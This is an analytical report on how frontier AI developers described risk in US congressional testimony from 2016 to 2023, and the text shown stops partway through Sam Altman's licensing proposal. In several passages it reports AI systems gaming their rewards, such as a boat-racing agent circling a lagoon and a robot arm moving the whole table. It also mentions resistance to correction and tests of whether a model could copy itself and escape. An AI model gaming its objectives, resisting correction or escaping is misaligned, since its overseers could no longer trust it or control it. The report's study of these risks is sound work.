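# How frontier AI developers described risk to legislators, 2016 to 2026

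## How legislative testimony works and how to compare it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They have testified to legislators since November 2016, when OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than a year old, sent its first witness to the US Senate. In hearings since then, their executives have described what could go wrong with AI, what their companies are doing about it and what they want from government.

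What AI developers ask of legislators has changed a good deal. At a June 2018 hearing, Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, mainly recommended starting to measure how fast the field was moving (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). Seven years later, in *Questions for the Record*, Jack Clark (2025) answered another House committee on behalf of Anthropic, which he co-founded, and asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips sold to countries such as China. The industry may have changed its mind, but the two men also spoke for different companies, and the second committee was set up to investigate competition with the Chinese Communist Party, so chips were likely to come up. It helps to know how each piece of testimony came about before comparing them.

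### Which companies count

A few companies have always led frontier AI development, but not always the same ones. Brockman told the House in 2018 that OpenAI, Facebook and DeepMind, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, were all trying to reach the same milestone, a system that could master complex strategy games. Microsoft was also a leading developer then. Former OpenAI employees, including Clark, founded Anthropic in 2021. Facebook renamed itself Meta the same year, Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google led the field. Brockman had introduced OpenAI to Congress as a nonprofit, and it set up a for-profit arm in 2019.

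It is harder to decide whether the Chinese company DeepSeek counts as a frontier developer. Clark reported that in Anthropic's tests DeepSeek's R1 model was about six months behind American ones in most areas, which seems close enough to count. But he distinguished DeepSeek from the "U.S. frontier AI labs", saying it had published no policy for testing its models for dangerous abilities. He may well have been right, but he was telling the committee this about a competitor.

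### How a hearing runs

Witnesses can testify to a Senate committee only if they are invited, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress. Committee staff look for candidates and often interview them first. Committees generally try to get a range of views, but they may invite only people who share one view. The chair then sends each witness a letter with the subject, the date and sometimes a limit on speaking time.

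Minority-party members of a committee can call their own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing if most of them ask before it ends. In the House they rarely need to invoke this rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025), because the two parties usually settle the witness list by negotiation.

A witness can decline an invitation to testify. The committee can then issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear, though committees use subpoenas mostly in investigations. The Congressional Research Service notes that most people accept because they see a valuable chance to publicize their views. The same is true of AI companies, which is a good reason to read their testimony as advocacy, even when it sounds candid.

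Witnesses file a prepared statement before the hearing. The Congressional Research Service's guide to testimony, *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), gives the usual deadline as 24 to 72 hours ahead. Committees seldom limit the statement's length. House witnesses from outside government must attach a CV and disclose any federal grants and contracts from the past 36 months that relate to the subject, along with related money from foreign governments. They must also say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organization with an interest in the matter. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) does not list shareholdings among the required disclosures.

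At the hearing, the witness delivers a much shorter version of the prepared statement. In the printed record of the 2018 hearing, Brockman's spoken statement takes up two pages and his prepared statement eight. The record also includes a statement from a fourth witness, Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon University, who missed the hearing because of a medical emergency.

Members then question the witnesses. Each House member gets five minutes, and some Senate committees have a similar limit, which leaves time for only a few quick exchanges. Members of the two parties usually take turns by seniority, although some committees go by order of arrival. In the Senate, committee staff often draft the questions, so a risk can enter the transcript because an aide thought of it.

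After a hearing, members can also send witnesses written questions, called questions for the record. Clark answered seven of them, from two members, in September 2025. In one, Representative Haley Stevens asked whether Congress should consider "guardrails or licensing structures" for open-source models, which anyone can download. Licensing would require developers to get government permission before building or releasing certain models. Clark replied that the government should be able to test such models, but he did not mention licensing. The omission was presumably deliberate, because witnesses answering in writing don't run out of time as they can in a hearing.

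Senate committees must post a transcript or recording within 21 business days of a hearing, and they usually publish a printed record later with the prepared statements and written answers. Several House committees let witnesses correct their transcripts, so the printed record is not always word for word. Some errors still remain, such as "combinational power" in the 2018 record, where Brockman almost certainly said "computational".

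### Oaths and false statements

Most Senate committees rarely put witnesses under oath at hearings on legislation. Oaths are more common in investigations and at confirmation hearings. Many committees leave the decision to the chair, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), but the Senate's Special Committee on Aging swears in everyone who testifies to matters of fact unless it waives the oath.

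Lying under oath is perjury, but lying without an oath can also be a crime under section 1001 of the federal criminal code if the speaker knows the statement is false and it is material, meaning it could influence the body that hears it. Perjury carries up to five years in prison, and so does a false statement to Congress of the kind an AI witness might make. Courts have convicted corporations as well as people under section 1001 (Congressional Research Service, *False Statements and Perjury*, 2024).

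Section 1001's coverage of ordinary hearings is less clear. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that the section did not cover the courts, and lower courts took the ruling to exclude Congress too. Legislators began working to restore coverage that year and passed a law in 1996, but they disagreed about how much to restore. The House Committee on the Judiciary's *Government Accountability Act of 1996* (1996), a report on an early version of that law, defends excluding unsworn testimony unless it is part of an authorized investigation. The committee feared that the threat of prosecution would discourage people from giving Congress information.

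The final law, Congress' *False Statements Accountability Act of 1996* (1996), covers administrative matters and "any investigation or review" under a committee's authority. Representative Bill McCollum, who had proposed the exception for Congress, told the House that "review", a newly added word, meant something a chair ordinarily starts as part of oversight or enforcement, and did not include routine fact gathering by staff. *Lying to Congress* (Wallace, 1998) nevertheless reads the law as covering "all forms of testimony", but its footnote cites a page of the House report on which the committee rejects that view.

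So a committee hearing to gather ideas for an AI bill falls in a gray area. This probably matters less than it seems, because much of what developers tell legislators about risk is forecast and opinion, and a prosecutor would have to prove that the witness knew it was false.

### What the record leaves out

A transcript is good evidence of what a witness said, to whom and on what date, but not of what the witness believed, because readers cannot tell from the words alone whether a witness is being sincere or strategic. An executive who privately worries about a risk may leave it out because nobody asked, or because investors are listening. Another may stress the same risk in the hope of rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

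Much contact also happens in private. The Congressional Research Service describes staff conversations and voluntary briefings as the "unseen but predominant" part of congressional investigations. Committees can take testimony in private interviews called depositions, and they can vote to close a hearing, for instance to protect national security. AI companies have also given closed briefings, and public transcripts don't include what they said there.

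The record also lacks the views of firms that legislators did not invite. If OpenAI testifies in a given year and Meta does not, the record contains OpenAI's view but no evidence of Meta's.

### Framing

Two witnesses can mention the same danger but, by framing it differently, leave legislators with different ideas of what to do about it. The communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing in 1993 as selecting some parts of reality and making them more prominent. A speaker can use framing to define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgment and recommend a remedy. The teaching page *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces his definition.

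Brockman's 2018 statement has all four. The problem he described was the rapid change that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could bring. He defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The causes he listed were machines with badly specified goals, malicious people, and an economy that grows for its own sake. His judgment was that developers should refuse to compete by lowering safety standards, and his remedy was measurement.

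Clark warned in 2025 that China might catch up, with models that rarely refused questions about biological weapons. He attributed this to gaps in the chip controls and to DeepSeek's lack of safeguards. He described the United States as the responsible party and said it should lead. He recommended tighter chip controls and a permanent legal basis for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

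Brockman and Clark both worried about people using AI to do harm. Brockman attributed the danger mainly to the technology and how fast it was moving, while Clark attributed it largely to a rival country. A list of the risks each man mentioned would leave out most of this difference.

### The comparison grid

A list is still useful because it is quick and can be applied the same way to every witness. The comparison grid has nine categories of risk.

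| Risk | What counts |
|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | AI systems treating some groups of people unfairly, for example in hiring or lending |
| Disinformation and impersonation | Fake text, images, voices or video that mislead people |
| Job loss | AI taking over work that people do for pay |
| Misuse for weapons or cyberattack | People using AI to make weapons or break into computer systems |
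| Misalignment and loss of control | AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend, or people losing the ability to correct or stop them |
| Harm to users, especially children | Damage to the people who use a product, such as encouragement of self-harm |
| Use of personal data and copyrighted work | Companies collecting private information, or training models on other people's work without permission |
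| Concentration of power | A few companies or officials gaining too much economic or political control through AI |
| Losing the technological lead to a rival state | China or another rival overtaking the United States or its allies |

Witnesses often run together misuse, misalignment and loss of control. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for a bad end, such as someone who gets a chatbot's help with a dangerous virus. Misalignment means that the system pursues something other than what its developers wanted, perhaps because they specified the goal badly. It requires no bad intentions from anyone. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the system. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, but engineers can also catch a misaligned system and retrain it or switch it off. A cyberattack therefore goes under misuse if a person ordered it and under misalignment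 if the system began it unasked. Faked voices and videos are also misuse, but they have their own row because they came up in hearings as a separate subject.

For each main appearance, this report marks each risk as absent, named, or explained and tied to a proposal for government action. A risk that the witness explains at length without a proposal still counts as named. A second mark records whether the witness raised the risk or only answered a question about it. These marks come at the end of the account of each group of hearings. A risk's absence means more at a broad hearing than at a narrow one. A witness who doesn't mention risks to children at a hearing on chip exports, for example, has probably just kept to the subject.

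Brockman's spoken statement of 2018 illustrates the method. He briefly raised misaligned goals and malicious users himself, so both count as named. The chair, Barbara Comstock, had already wondered aloud whether people might one day "lose control over machines of our own creation", but her words don't count toward his marks. Neither danger gets the higher mark because his proposal to measure progress concerned AGI in general, though a more generous reader could reasonably disagree. He also named concentration of power when he said that the benefits should go to people at large and not to one small group. He did not mention bias, although Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who spoke next, came back to it three times.

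## Hearings before ChatGPT, 2016 to 2022

OpenAI first testified to Congress on November 30, 2016, exactly six years before it released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI a subject of everyday politics. Over those six years, the dangers described by witnesses from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic changed considerably, but the witnesses mostly asked for the same two things: more money for research and better government information about how fast AI was improving.

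### The first Senate hearing

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas chaired "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence," a Senate Commerce subcommittee hearing, on November 30, 2016. He wanted a "broad overview" of the technology, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016). The five witnesses included Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research lab in Redmond. The hearing is a good place to try out the comparison grid because its broad scope let witnesses raise almost any risk, and Brockman's prepared statement is short enough to mark passage by passage.

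*Statement of Greg Brockman* began with foreign competition. Brockman wrote that the United States had a lead in AI but "hardly a monopoly". Chinese teams had won the top categories of an image recognition contest that year, and South Korea had announced a billion-dollar AI fund. This report therefore counts losing the technological lead among the risks named in the statement.

He then made three requests. First, he asked that companies compete on applications but cooperate on basic research. He wrote that industry labs were "publishing everything they discover" and that this openness had drawn the world's AI researchers to the United States. But the labs did keep some things back. DeepMind, for instance, had published the techniques it used to master Atari video games, but not its work applying them to Google's data centers.

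Brockman also wanted the government to spend more on basic research. It had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI work in 2015, and he cited evidence from the White House economist Jason Furman that the best level of basic research funding for society is two to four times the actual level. At the hearing he said of such research that "we cannot do too much of it", Route Fifty (2016) reported. He justified the spending by arguing that breakthroughs should happen in America. Losing the lead is the only risk in the statement that gets the higher mark, because he explained it and tied it to a proposal.

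Brockman wrote in this passage that the AI field had "a significant gender bias towards men", which could mislead a reader who searches for keywords. He was describing who works in AI, not how AI systems treat people, so bias in AI systems is still absent from the passage.

Brockman's second request was for public measurement and contests. In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a race for self-driving cars over a 150-mile desert course, and the best car covered seven miles. Three years later, six of eleven teams finished a harder course in a mock city. Brockman wanted more contests like these, and he wanted the government to monitor the whole field and forecast its progress. His concern was hype. He wrote that advanced AI had "seemed just around the corner for decades" and that officials needed data to tell which parts of it were actually advancing. He expected general systems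 that could handle many different tasks and said they would need new tests, but he described nothing that might go wrong with them, so the passage earns no marks.

Brockman's third request was for industry and government to coordinate early on safety, security and ethics. The internet's designers had treated security as an afterthought, he wrote, and hackers were still breaking into companies such as the retailer Target as a result. As an example of a better approach, he cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that OpenAI had worked on with researchers from Stanford, Berkeley and Google. He called it a roadmap for safety research but did not tell the senators what any of the problems were.

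Brockman did explain the paper two years later, in written answers that appear in the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2018). He wrote that it describes what researchers must solve so that AI systems act "in accordance with our actual objectives". That is misalignment, so the 2016 citation counts as naming the risk, but only barely, because a senator who didn't look up the footnote would have learned nothing about it. The proposal he made alongside the citation was also modest. He suggested that a White House subcommittee on machine learning meet with companies, which could then learn what to monitor in their own work and give officials the "telemetry" they needed.

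Brockman did not raise the other seven risks. He mentioned jobs only to say that AI would create new ones. He said AI's benefits should reach everyone but did not say who might otherwise keep them. He did not discuss fake media, weapons, personal data or harm to users, and he cited the attack on Target as a lesson from the internet rather than a warning about AI.

Senators brought up some of what Brockman had left out. Bill Nelson of Florida asked, "If a whole occupation is suddenly displaced, what do we do?", as Inverse reported. The committee also quoted Elon Musk, then co-chair of OpenAI, who had compared building AI to "summoning the demon". Brockman thought general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away", according to The Register (2016), and that questions people could already answer were more important.

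### Microsoft's longer list

In *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2016) gave the same senators a much fuller account of what could go wrong, even though he worked for a large company with products to sell. He discussed job losses, safety, bias, manipulation, privacy and cybersecurity, each under its own heading.

Horvitz wrote that companies and governments would soon use AI in cars, surgery and weapons, where it might take "costly, unintended actions". Attackers might tamper with a system, or it might encounter a situation its designers had never considered. He also reported fears that smart systems could alter "their own operating parameters and machinery", the closest either statement came to describing loss of control. He treated these risks as an engineering problem, and said researchers could prove limits on a system's behavior in advance, monitor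 it while it ran, and borrow fail-safe designs from other fields. He cited "Concrete Problems" as well, so both companies cited the same paper to Congress on the same day.

His example of bias was software that helps judges decide who gets bail. He warned that the software could amplify any past unfairness reflected in its data. Well before deepfakes came up at these hearings, he also thought someone could build systems that influence people's beliefs without their noticing.

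Horvitz's proposals were mild compared with the dangers he listed. He asked for public research money, retraining for workers, and privacy rules that would not limit innovation. He wrote that formal industry standards on ethical questions "may make sense" later, as people gained experience with the technology. For most of the risks he named, he suggested only more research.

### Deepfakes and malicious use

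OpenAI next appeared on April 18, 2018, at *Game Changers*, the last of three hearings on AI held by a House Oversight subcommittee. Jack Clark, then the company's strategy and communications director, raised several dangers that Brockman had not mentioned 17 months earlier.

In 2017, free software appeared that could put one person's face on another's body in a video, and people were using it to make pornography with celebrities' faces. Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, warned that the same technique would work on politicians, and called the prospects for automated propaganda "chilling and real". OpenAI had just helped write a report on how criminals and hostile states might misuse AI, and Clark gave examples from it, including AI-assisted hacking and cleaning robots converted to deliver bombs.

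Clark argued that ordinary controls would not work well against misuse, because the same software that finds tumors in x-rays can also help to target people. He noted that this software spreads easily, runs on ordinary computers, and has developers all over the world. FedScoop quoted him telling the subcommittee that existing regulatory tools "are and will be insufficient". He asked for ethical norms rather than stronger tools. He wrote that developers should think like an attacker and think twice before releasing something that others could easily misuse. He also wanted government to join the discussion, and said the resulting norms could later become "templates for law".

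As evidence that norms work, Clark said researchers had exposed bias in AI systems and companies had usually fixed it, with no need for "hard laws". This is not very convincing, because public embarrassment gives a company a reason to fix its product but has no such effect on a propagandist with a free copy of the software.

Clark made a stronger case for measurement. Forecasters disagreed about AI's effect on jobs, for example. The World Economic Forum expected AI to destroy about 7 million jobs worldwide by 2020 and create 2 million, while the research firm Gartner expected it to create more than it destroyed. Clark suggested making one agency the "pre-eminent measurer of AI", probably the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which would later house CAISI. He also raised the idea of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had written more than 700 reports for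 Congress before it closed in 1995. Clark helped run the AI Index, a Stanford project that measures progress in AI, so his recommendations were close to his own work.

Clark attached OpenAI's new charter, a public statement of its principles. In it, the company promised that if a careful, well-intentioned project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. The company also expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". This was a change from 2016, when Brockman had presented open publication as one of America's great strengths, though Clark didn't draw attention to the change.

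### Brockman on AGI

On June 26, 2018, Brockman testified to two subcommittees of the House Science Committee about AGI, which he had largely avoided discussing in the Senate. *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* divided OpenAI's work into three arms. The capabilities arm built advanced systems, such as one that had learned a complicated video game by playing 180 years' worth of games against itself every day. The safety arm worked on making AGI do what its operators intend, and had recently developed an early technique for people to monitor advanced systems. The policy arm studied AGI's effects on society and informed policymakers.

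Brockman based most of his case for paying attention on one trend. The computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every three and a half months for six years, he wrote, a 300,000-fold increase. At the usual rate of improvement in computers, known as Moore's law, the increase would have been about 12-fold. He argued that nobody could confidently rule out this trend producing AGI soon, but he did not claim that it would.

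Others at the hearing were more skeptical. The chair, Barbara Comstock, said AGI was decades away, and Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, doubted that anyone would achieve it for decades "if at all". In 2016 Brockman had given a range of ten to a hundred years. When a member asked about the disagreement at this hearing, he no longer gave a minimum, saying that for the next five years "we're in a fog".

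The prepared statement covers what could go wrong in more detail than his spoken version. He expected the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s, and worried that people could reach a bad outcome before they noticed they were heading toward it. He asked what people would do when work took up less of life, and whether everyone would still matter or only "the humans who own a share in the technology itself". He compared an AI system blindly pursuing a badly specified goal to the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008. He gave fairness, privacy and bias one sentence. He wrote that companies already had the most incentive to fix those problems, whereas AGI's problems were neglected.

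Brockman had also changed his position on international competition. In 2016 he had told senators that the United States "must lead". Now he warned that a military race toward AGI would push governments to deploy it before checking that it was safe, and he asked policymakers to lay the foundations for international coordination. He thought governments could start by comparing their measurements of AI progress. Representative Randy Weber then asked all three witnesses, yes or no, whether losing dominance in AI would put the country "in a really bad spot". Brockman and the other two said yes.

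Representative Jerry McNerney asked whether Congress should create an agency for AI. Brockman replied that existing agencies were "well set up for this", according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology transcript, and said he was encouraged that members were thinking of giving the job to NIST.

Brockman's written answers after the hearing contain some of the clearest explanations in OpenAI's early testimony. Comstock had asked how people might use AGI in an attack. Brockman wrote in the House Science Committee record that advanced AI could make attacks easier to carry out and harder to trace, and he pointed to the report on malicious use. Representative Neal Dunn asked whether an algorithm might one day "override data input". Brockman responded by describing a system that OpenAI had trained to get the highest score in a boat-racing game, assuming that it would learn to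 finish the race. Instead, it found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over the same targets each time they reappeared, while catching fire and crashing into other boats.

Brockman explained that the boat had done exactly what the programmers rewarded, which was not what they wanted, and had not ignored its data. Programmers can write down a score much more easily than the spirit of a game. He then cited "Concrete Problems" again, this time explaining what it was about. He gave that explanation only in an appendix, and only because Dunn had asked a slightly odd question.

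When Representative Jacky Rosen asked about bias, Brockman suggested that governments might create datasets that represent their whole populations, because private developers relied on whatever the market provided. He made no other proposal specifically about bias.

### GPT-2 and its staged release

Clark testified twice in June 2019. On June 13 he spoke to the House Intelligence Committee about deepfakes and other manipulated media as a threat to national security. The committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, opened the hearing with an altered video of Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House. The Register (2019) pointed out that the video wasn't strictly a deepfake, because nobody had used machine learning to make it.

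Clark (2019) told the committee in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* that the problem of AI-generated fakes would get worse and that few technical fixes would work alone. He said that anyone with a good graphics card could make them, and that he had found plenty of free tools online while preparing his testimony. He added that the methods were hard to restrict because researchers also used them to analyze health data and design bridges.

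OpenAI had recently faced the problem with GPT-2, an early ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in a large amount of public text, but it had picked up other abilities, such as summarizing articles and translating crudely. When staff gave it an opening in the style of a news story, it was more likely to continue in that style. They began to worry about fake articles, impersonation and "troll-grade propaganda".

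AI researchers normally published their systems in full. OpenAI instead released a small version of GPT-2 in February 2019 and a medium one in May, and Clark said it would publish its thinking about larger ones in August. The pauses gave the company time to watch how people used each version and to see what other researchers were building. Meanwhile, it shared larger versions privately with some companies and universities so they could study the dangers and possible defenses. OpenAI released the full model that November.

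Clark wrote that OpenAI was "somewhat uncertain as to the threat" and did not know how to gather evidence about it systematically or weigh it against the benefits of publishing. The company had chosen caution partly to start a conversation about what researchers should release. His account is therefore better evidence of how OpenAI wanted developers to behave than of how dangerous GPT-2 was. He asked Congress to fund studies of how other sciences, such as gene editing, handle research that people could misuse, but he did not ask it to require staged release.

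His other proposals were mostly about information. He wanted steady funding for detection tools, labels on social media posts of unknown origin, editing software that keeps a log of changes, and public education. He also wanted government to bring experts together to agree on how to measure both the quality of fakes and the ability of software to spot them, because, he said, "we don't know!" He suspected that "large-scale regulation" would be worth considering later, as the technology improved, which was further than OpenAI had gone before. But he reported that AI researchers and others he had consulted thought it unproductive to regulate basic research.

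### Bias and the boat again

Thirteen days later, on June 26, Clark testified before the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology at a hearing titled "Artificial Intelligence: Societal and Ethical Implications". He cited the work of another witness, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, who had found that commercial image systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned women. He argued that AI had become "good enough" to sell, but that people should ask "good enough *for whom?*"

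In a second statement, also titled *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2019) distinguished AI failures caused by how people built and tested a system from those caused by the learning algorithm. His example of the first was Google's photo software, which had labeled a Black man as a gorilla, probably because the company had collected too little data and had not tested for the problem. For the second, he used the boat example and added a simulated robot arm that was supposed to slide a hockey puck across a table but learned to move the whole table. He referred members to "Concrete Problems" in a footnote for a fuller account.

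Misalignment had appeared only as a citation in 2016 and in an appendix answer in 2018, but Clark discussed it in the main text of his prepared statement. He didn't present it as urgent. He thought failures of process were doing more harm at the time, while failures of the algorithm "may be significant in the long-term". He warned that such weaknesses could grow as companies used more computing power, unless the algorithms and the companies' governance improved. He also blamed some failures on both causes. For example, a company might build a video recommendation system to maximize engagement, neglect to study its effects on users, and end up steering people to extremist material.

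Clark asked for "the equivalent of a publicly funded weather forecasting service" for AI. He also wanted NIST or a similar agency to develop a suite of bias tests, and federal agencies to disclose which AI systems they buy. He said funding for academic research should cover AI safety, including tools to check systems for "incorrigible behaviors", meaning resistance to correction.

Clark's June 13 statement for OpenAI discussed fake media at length, while his June 26 statement discussed biased systems and misspecified goals. None of these topics appeared in both. OpenAI's view of the risks is unlikely to have changed in two weeks, but Clark was writing for different committees. That is a reason for caution about inferring a trend from any single appearance.

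In another footnote, Clark explained that he could be so blunt because OpenAI did "not deploy commercial products into the world" and so had no business that regulation could hurt. That was true at the time, but OpenAI had set up its for-profit arm earlier in 2019 and launched its first commercial product in June 2020. Clark and Brockman had both called OpenAI a nonprofit in 2018, but neither of Clark's 2019 statements does.

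### Anthropic's first appearance

Clark testified again on September 29, 2022, now as a co-founder of Anthropic, at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing *Securing U.S. Leadership in Emerging Compute Technologies* (2022). In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2022), he thanked the senators for the recently passed CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American chipmaking and authorizes research spending. He mainly argued that "testing and experimental infrastructure" would let the country benefit from the industrialization of AI. The hearing also covered other technologies, including quantum computing. MeriTalk reported that witnesses urged the government to invest continuously so that China would not pull ahead.

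Witnesses kept asking for measurement, even after Clark changed companies, but their reasons changed. In 2016 Brockman thought it would help officials see through hype. By 2018 he feared that AGI could take them by surprise. Clark first cited jobs, then fake media and bias, and in 2022 he presented testing as a way to get more out of a growing industry. Measurement was easy to ask for because it would place little burden on developers and members were unlikely to object to knowing more. In the prepared statements from 2016 to 2019, no witness asked for licensing or for required testing before release. Later sections cover what became of the request for measurement in law, and the British Parliament's inquiries from the same years.

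### The grid marks

The table covers the six appearances at hearings specifically about AI. "Proposal" means the higher mark, and "asked" means a mark based only on an answer to a question.

| Risk | Brockman, Nov. 2016 | Horvitz, Nov. 2016 | Clark, Apr. 2018 | Brockman, June 2018 | Clark, June 13, 2019 | Clark, June 26, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Absent | Named | Named | Named; proposal (asked) | Absent | Proposal |
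| Disinformation and impersonation | Absent | Named | Proposal | Named | Proposal | Absent |
| Job loss | Absent | Proposal | Proposal | Named | Absent | Absent |
| Misuse for weapons or cyberattack | Absent | Named | Proposal | Proposal | Absent | Absent |
| Misalignment and loss of control | Named | Named | Proposal | Proposal | Absent | Proposal |
| Harm to users, especially children | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named |
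| Use of personal data and copyrighted work | Absent | Proposal | Absent | Named | Absent | Absent |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Named | Named | Absent | Absent |
| Losing the technological lead to a rival state | Proposal | Absent | Proposal | Named (asked) | Absent | Absent |

The marks are based on prepared statements. Brockman's marks for June 2018 also include his spoken testimony and written answers, which gave him more chances to mention a topic. Based on his spoken statement alone, misuse and misalignment would each be marked only "named". Both marks are higher here because his prepared statement tied the two risks, somewhat loosely, to international coordination.

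A few other marks are debatable. Horvitz is marked for disinformation because it is the closest row, but he wrote about hidden manipulation, not fakes. In April 2018 Clark warned that the United States could squander its chance to lead, but he didn't name a rival, and concentration of power appears only in the attached charter. His only mark for harm to users comes from the passage about video recommendations. None of the six statements mentions children as users of AI, or authors and artists whose work companies train on.

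## The 2023 Senate hearings

On May 16, 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate to license his industry. None of the developers' witnesses between 2016 and 2019 had asked for regulation that strict. Altman was testifying at the first of three hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held between May and September. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, both thought Congress had waited too long to regulate social media and did not want to repeat the mistake with AI.

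Blumenthal opened the May hearing with a recording in which software trained on his speeches imitated his voice, reading text written by ChatGPT. Thirteen senators attended, four of them from outside the subcommittee, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record. The Judiciary Committee customarily swears in its witnesses, so the legal doubts about unsworn testimony don't apply here.

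Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them". His remark appears in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush transcript that the news site Tech Policy Press published the same day.

### Altman's prepared statement

Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, wrote mostly about what people did with ChatGPT and how OpenAI kept it safe. He included separate headings for privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic impacts. Under most of them, he described the company's precautions and said little about the harm those precautions were meant to prevent. His passage on cybersecurity, for instance, is mainly about stopping outsiders from stealing OpenAI's models. He acknowledged only at the end that people could use AI to carry out attacks.

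OpenAI spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4, then its most advanced model, before releasing it. Outside experts probed the model for false statements, hateful content, disinformation and information about weapons, an exercise known as red teaming. Citing OpenAI's own report on the model, Altman said the finished version refused more than 99% of requests for content that OpenAI prohibited and was 40% more likely than its predecessor to produce factual content.

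He also argued that a company can't anticipate every abuse while a model is still in the laboratory, so it should release models gradually and learn from how people use them. Clark had said something similar about GPT-2 in 2019, when OpenAI had nothing to sell. By 2023 the same policy also brought products to market, which made it easier to recommend, though that doesn't make it wrong.

Altman mentioned AGI only as OpenAI's purpose and as something its nonprofit parent would govern. He did not explain how it might go wrong. He came closest in a sentence about the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had tested GPT-4's "ability to carry out certain autonomous actions". He did not say why that ability might be a concern, and the explanation was only in the source cited in a footnote. Brockman's statement of June 2018 had been mostly about AGI, so OpenAI's written testimony told Congress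 less about the subject after five years of rapid progress.

Altman expected AI to have "profound impacts on the labor market", creating some jobs and eliminating others. He mentioned updating unemployment insurance and helping displaced workers as ideas that OpenAI was paying people to study. He wrote that the company's goal was "not to shape these policies directly".

### Altman's answers

Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier written statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which he called his own biggest nightmare, and asked Altman what his was. Altman gave a long and fairly optimistic answer about jobs.

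Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and industry critic testifying beside Altman, pointed out that Altman had not answered the question. Altman then said that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He added that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" and that this was a big part of why he had come. He said it could happen in many ways but described none of them. People have often quoted the exchange since. In July, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio overstated it when he told the same subcommittee that Altman had said "terribly wrong".

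Altman was more specific about elections. Hawley described research suggesting that language models could predict public opinion, and asked whether campaigns or foreign governments might use them to steer voters. Altman called this "one of my areas of greatest concern". He worried about models that could manipulate people one at a time, in conversation, and noted that an election was coming the next year. He said people had learned to distrust altered photographs after Photoshop appeared, and that AI would be like that "but on steroids". He wanted rules requiring companies to disclose when someone is talking to an AI system or looking at generated content. When Amy Klobuchar showed that ChatGPT would write a tweet sending voters to a made-up polling place, he replied that OpenAI could at least detect someone producing such tweets in bulk.

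Altman said GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature" and was good at tasks rather than whole jobs, but that it would still "entirely automate away some jobs". He expected the new jobs to be better and thought government would have to do most of the work to soften the change. Marcus disagreed, and thought AGI would eventually replace a large share of human work, though nobody knew how soon.

Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii asked why labeling generated images required a licensing system. Altman agreed that it didn't. He said he wanted licenses because of where the technology was heading rather than what current models could do, and that governments should treat AGI as seriously as other very powerful technologies. Near the end, he said it was appropriate that the hearing had mostly covered current risks, but asked senators to leave time for future ones.

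Hawley also asked about an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he opposed a pause of fixed length. He preferred audits and safety standards, and expected that developers would sometimes have to stop because they had found something they didn't understand.

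### The licensing proposal

During the morning, Altman endorsed more regulation than he had proposed in his prepared statement. There he had suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability, but he had not mentioned a new agency. Registration is much weaker than licensing, since a company can register a model without anyone approving it. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina later compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a license, and asked whether an agency should be able to issue licenses for AI and take them away. Altman said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic about that".

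John Kennedy of Louisiana soon gave him a chance to set out the whole plan. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and to name two or three reforms in plain English. Altman named three:

- A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could withdraw the license.
- The government would write safety standards built around tests for dangerous abilities. Altman's example was a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. A model would have to pass specific tests before release.
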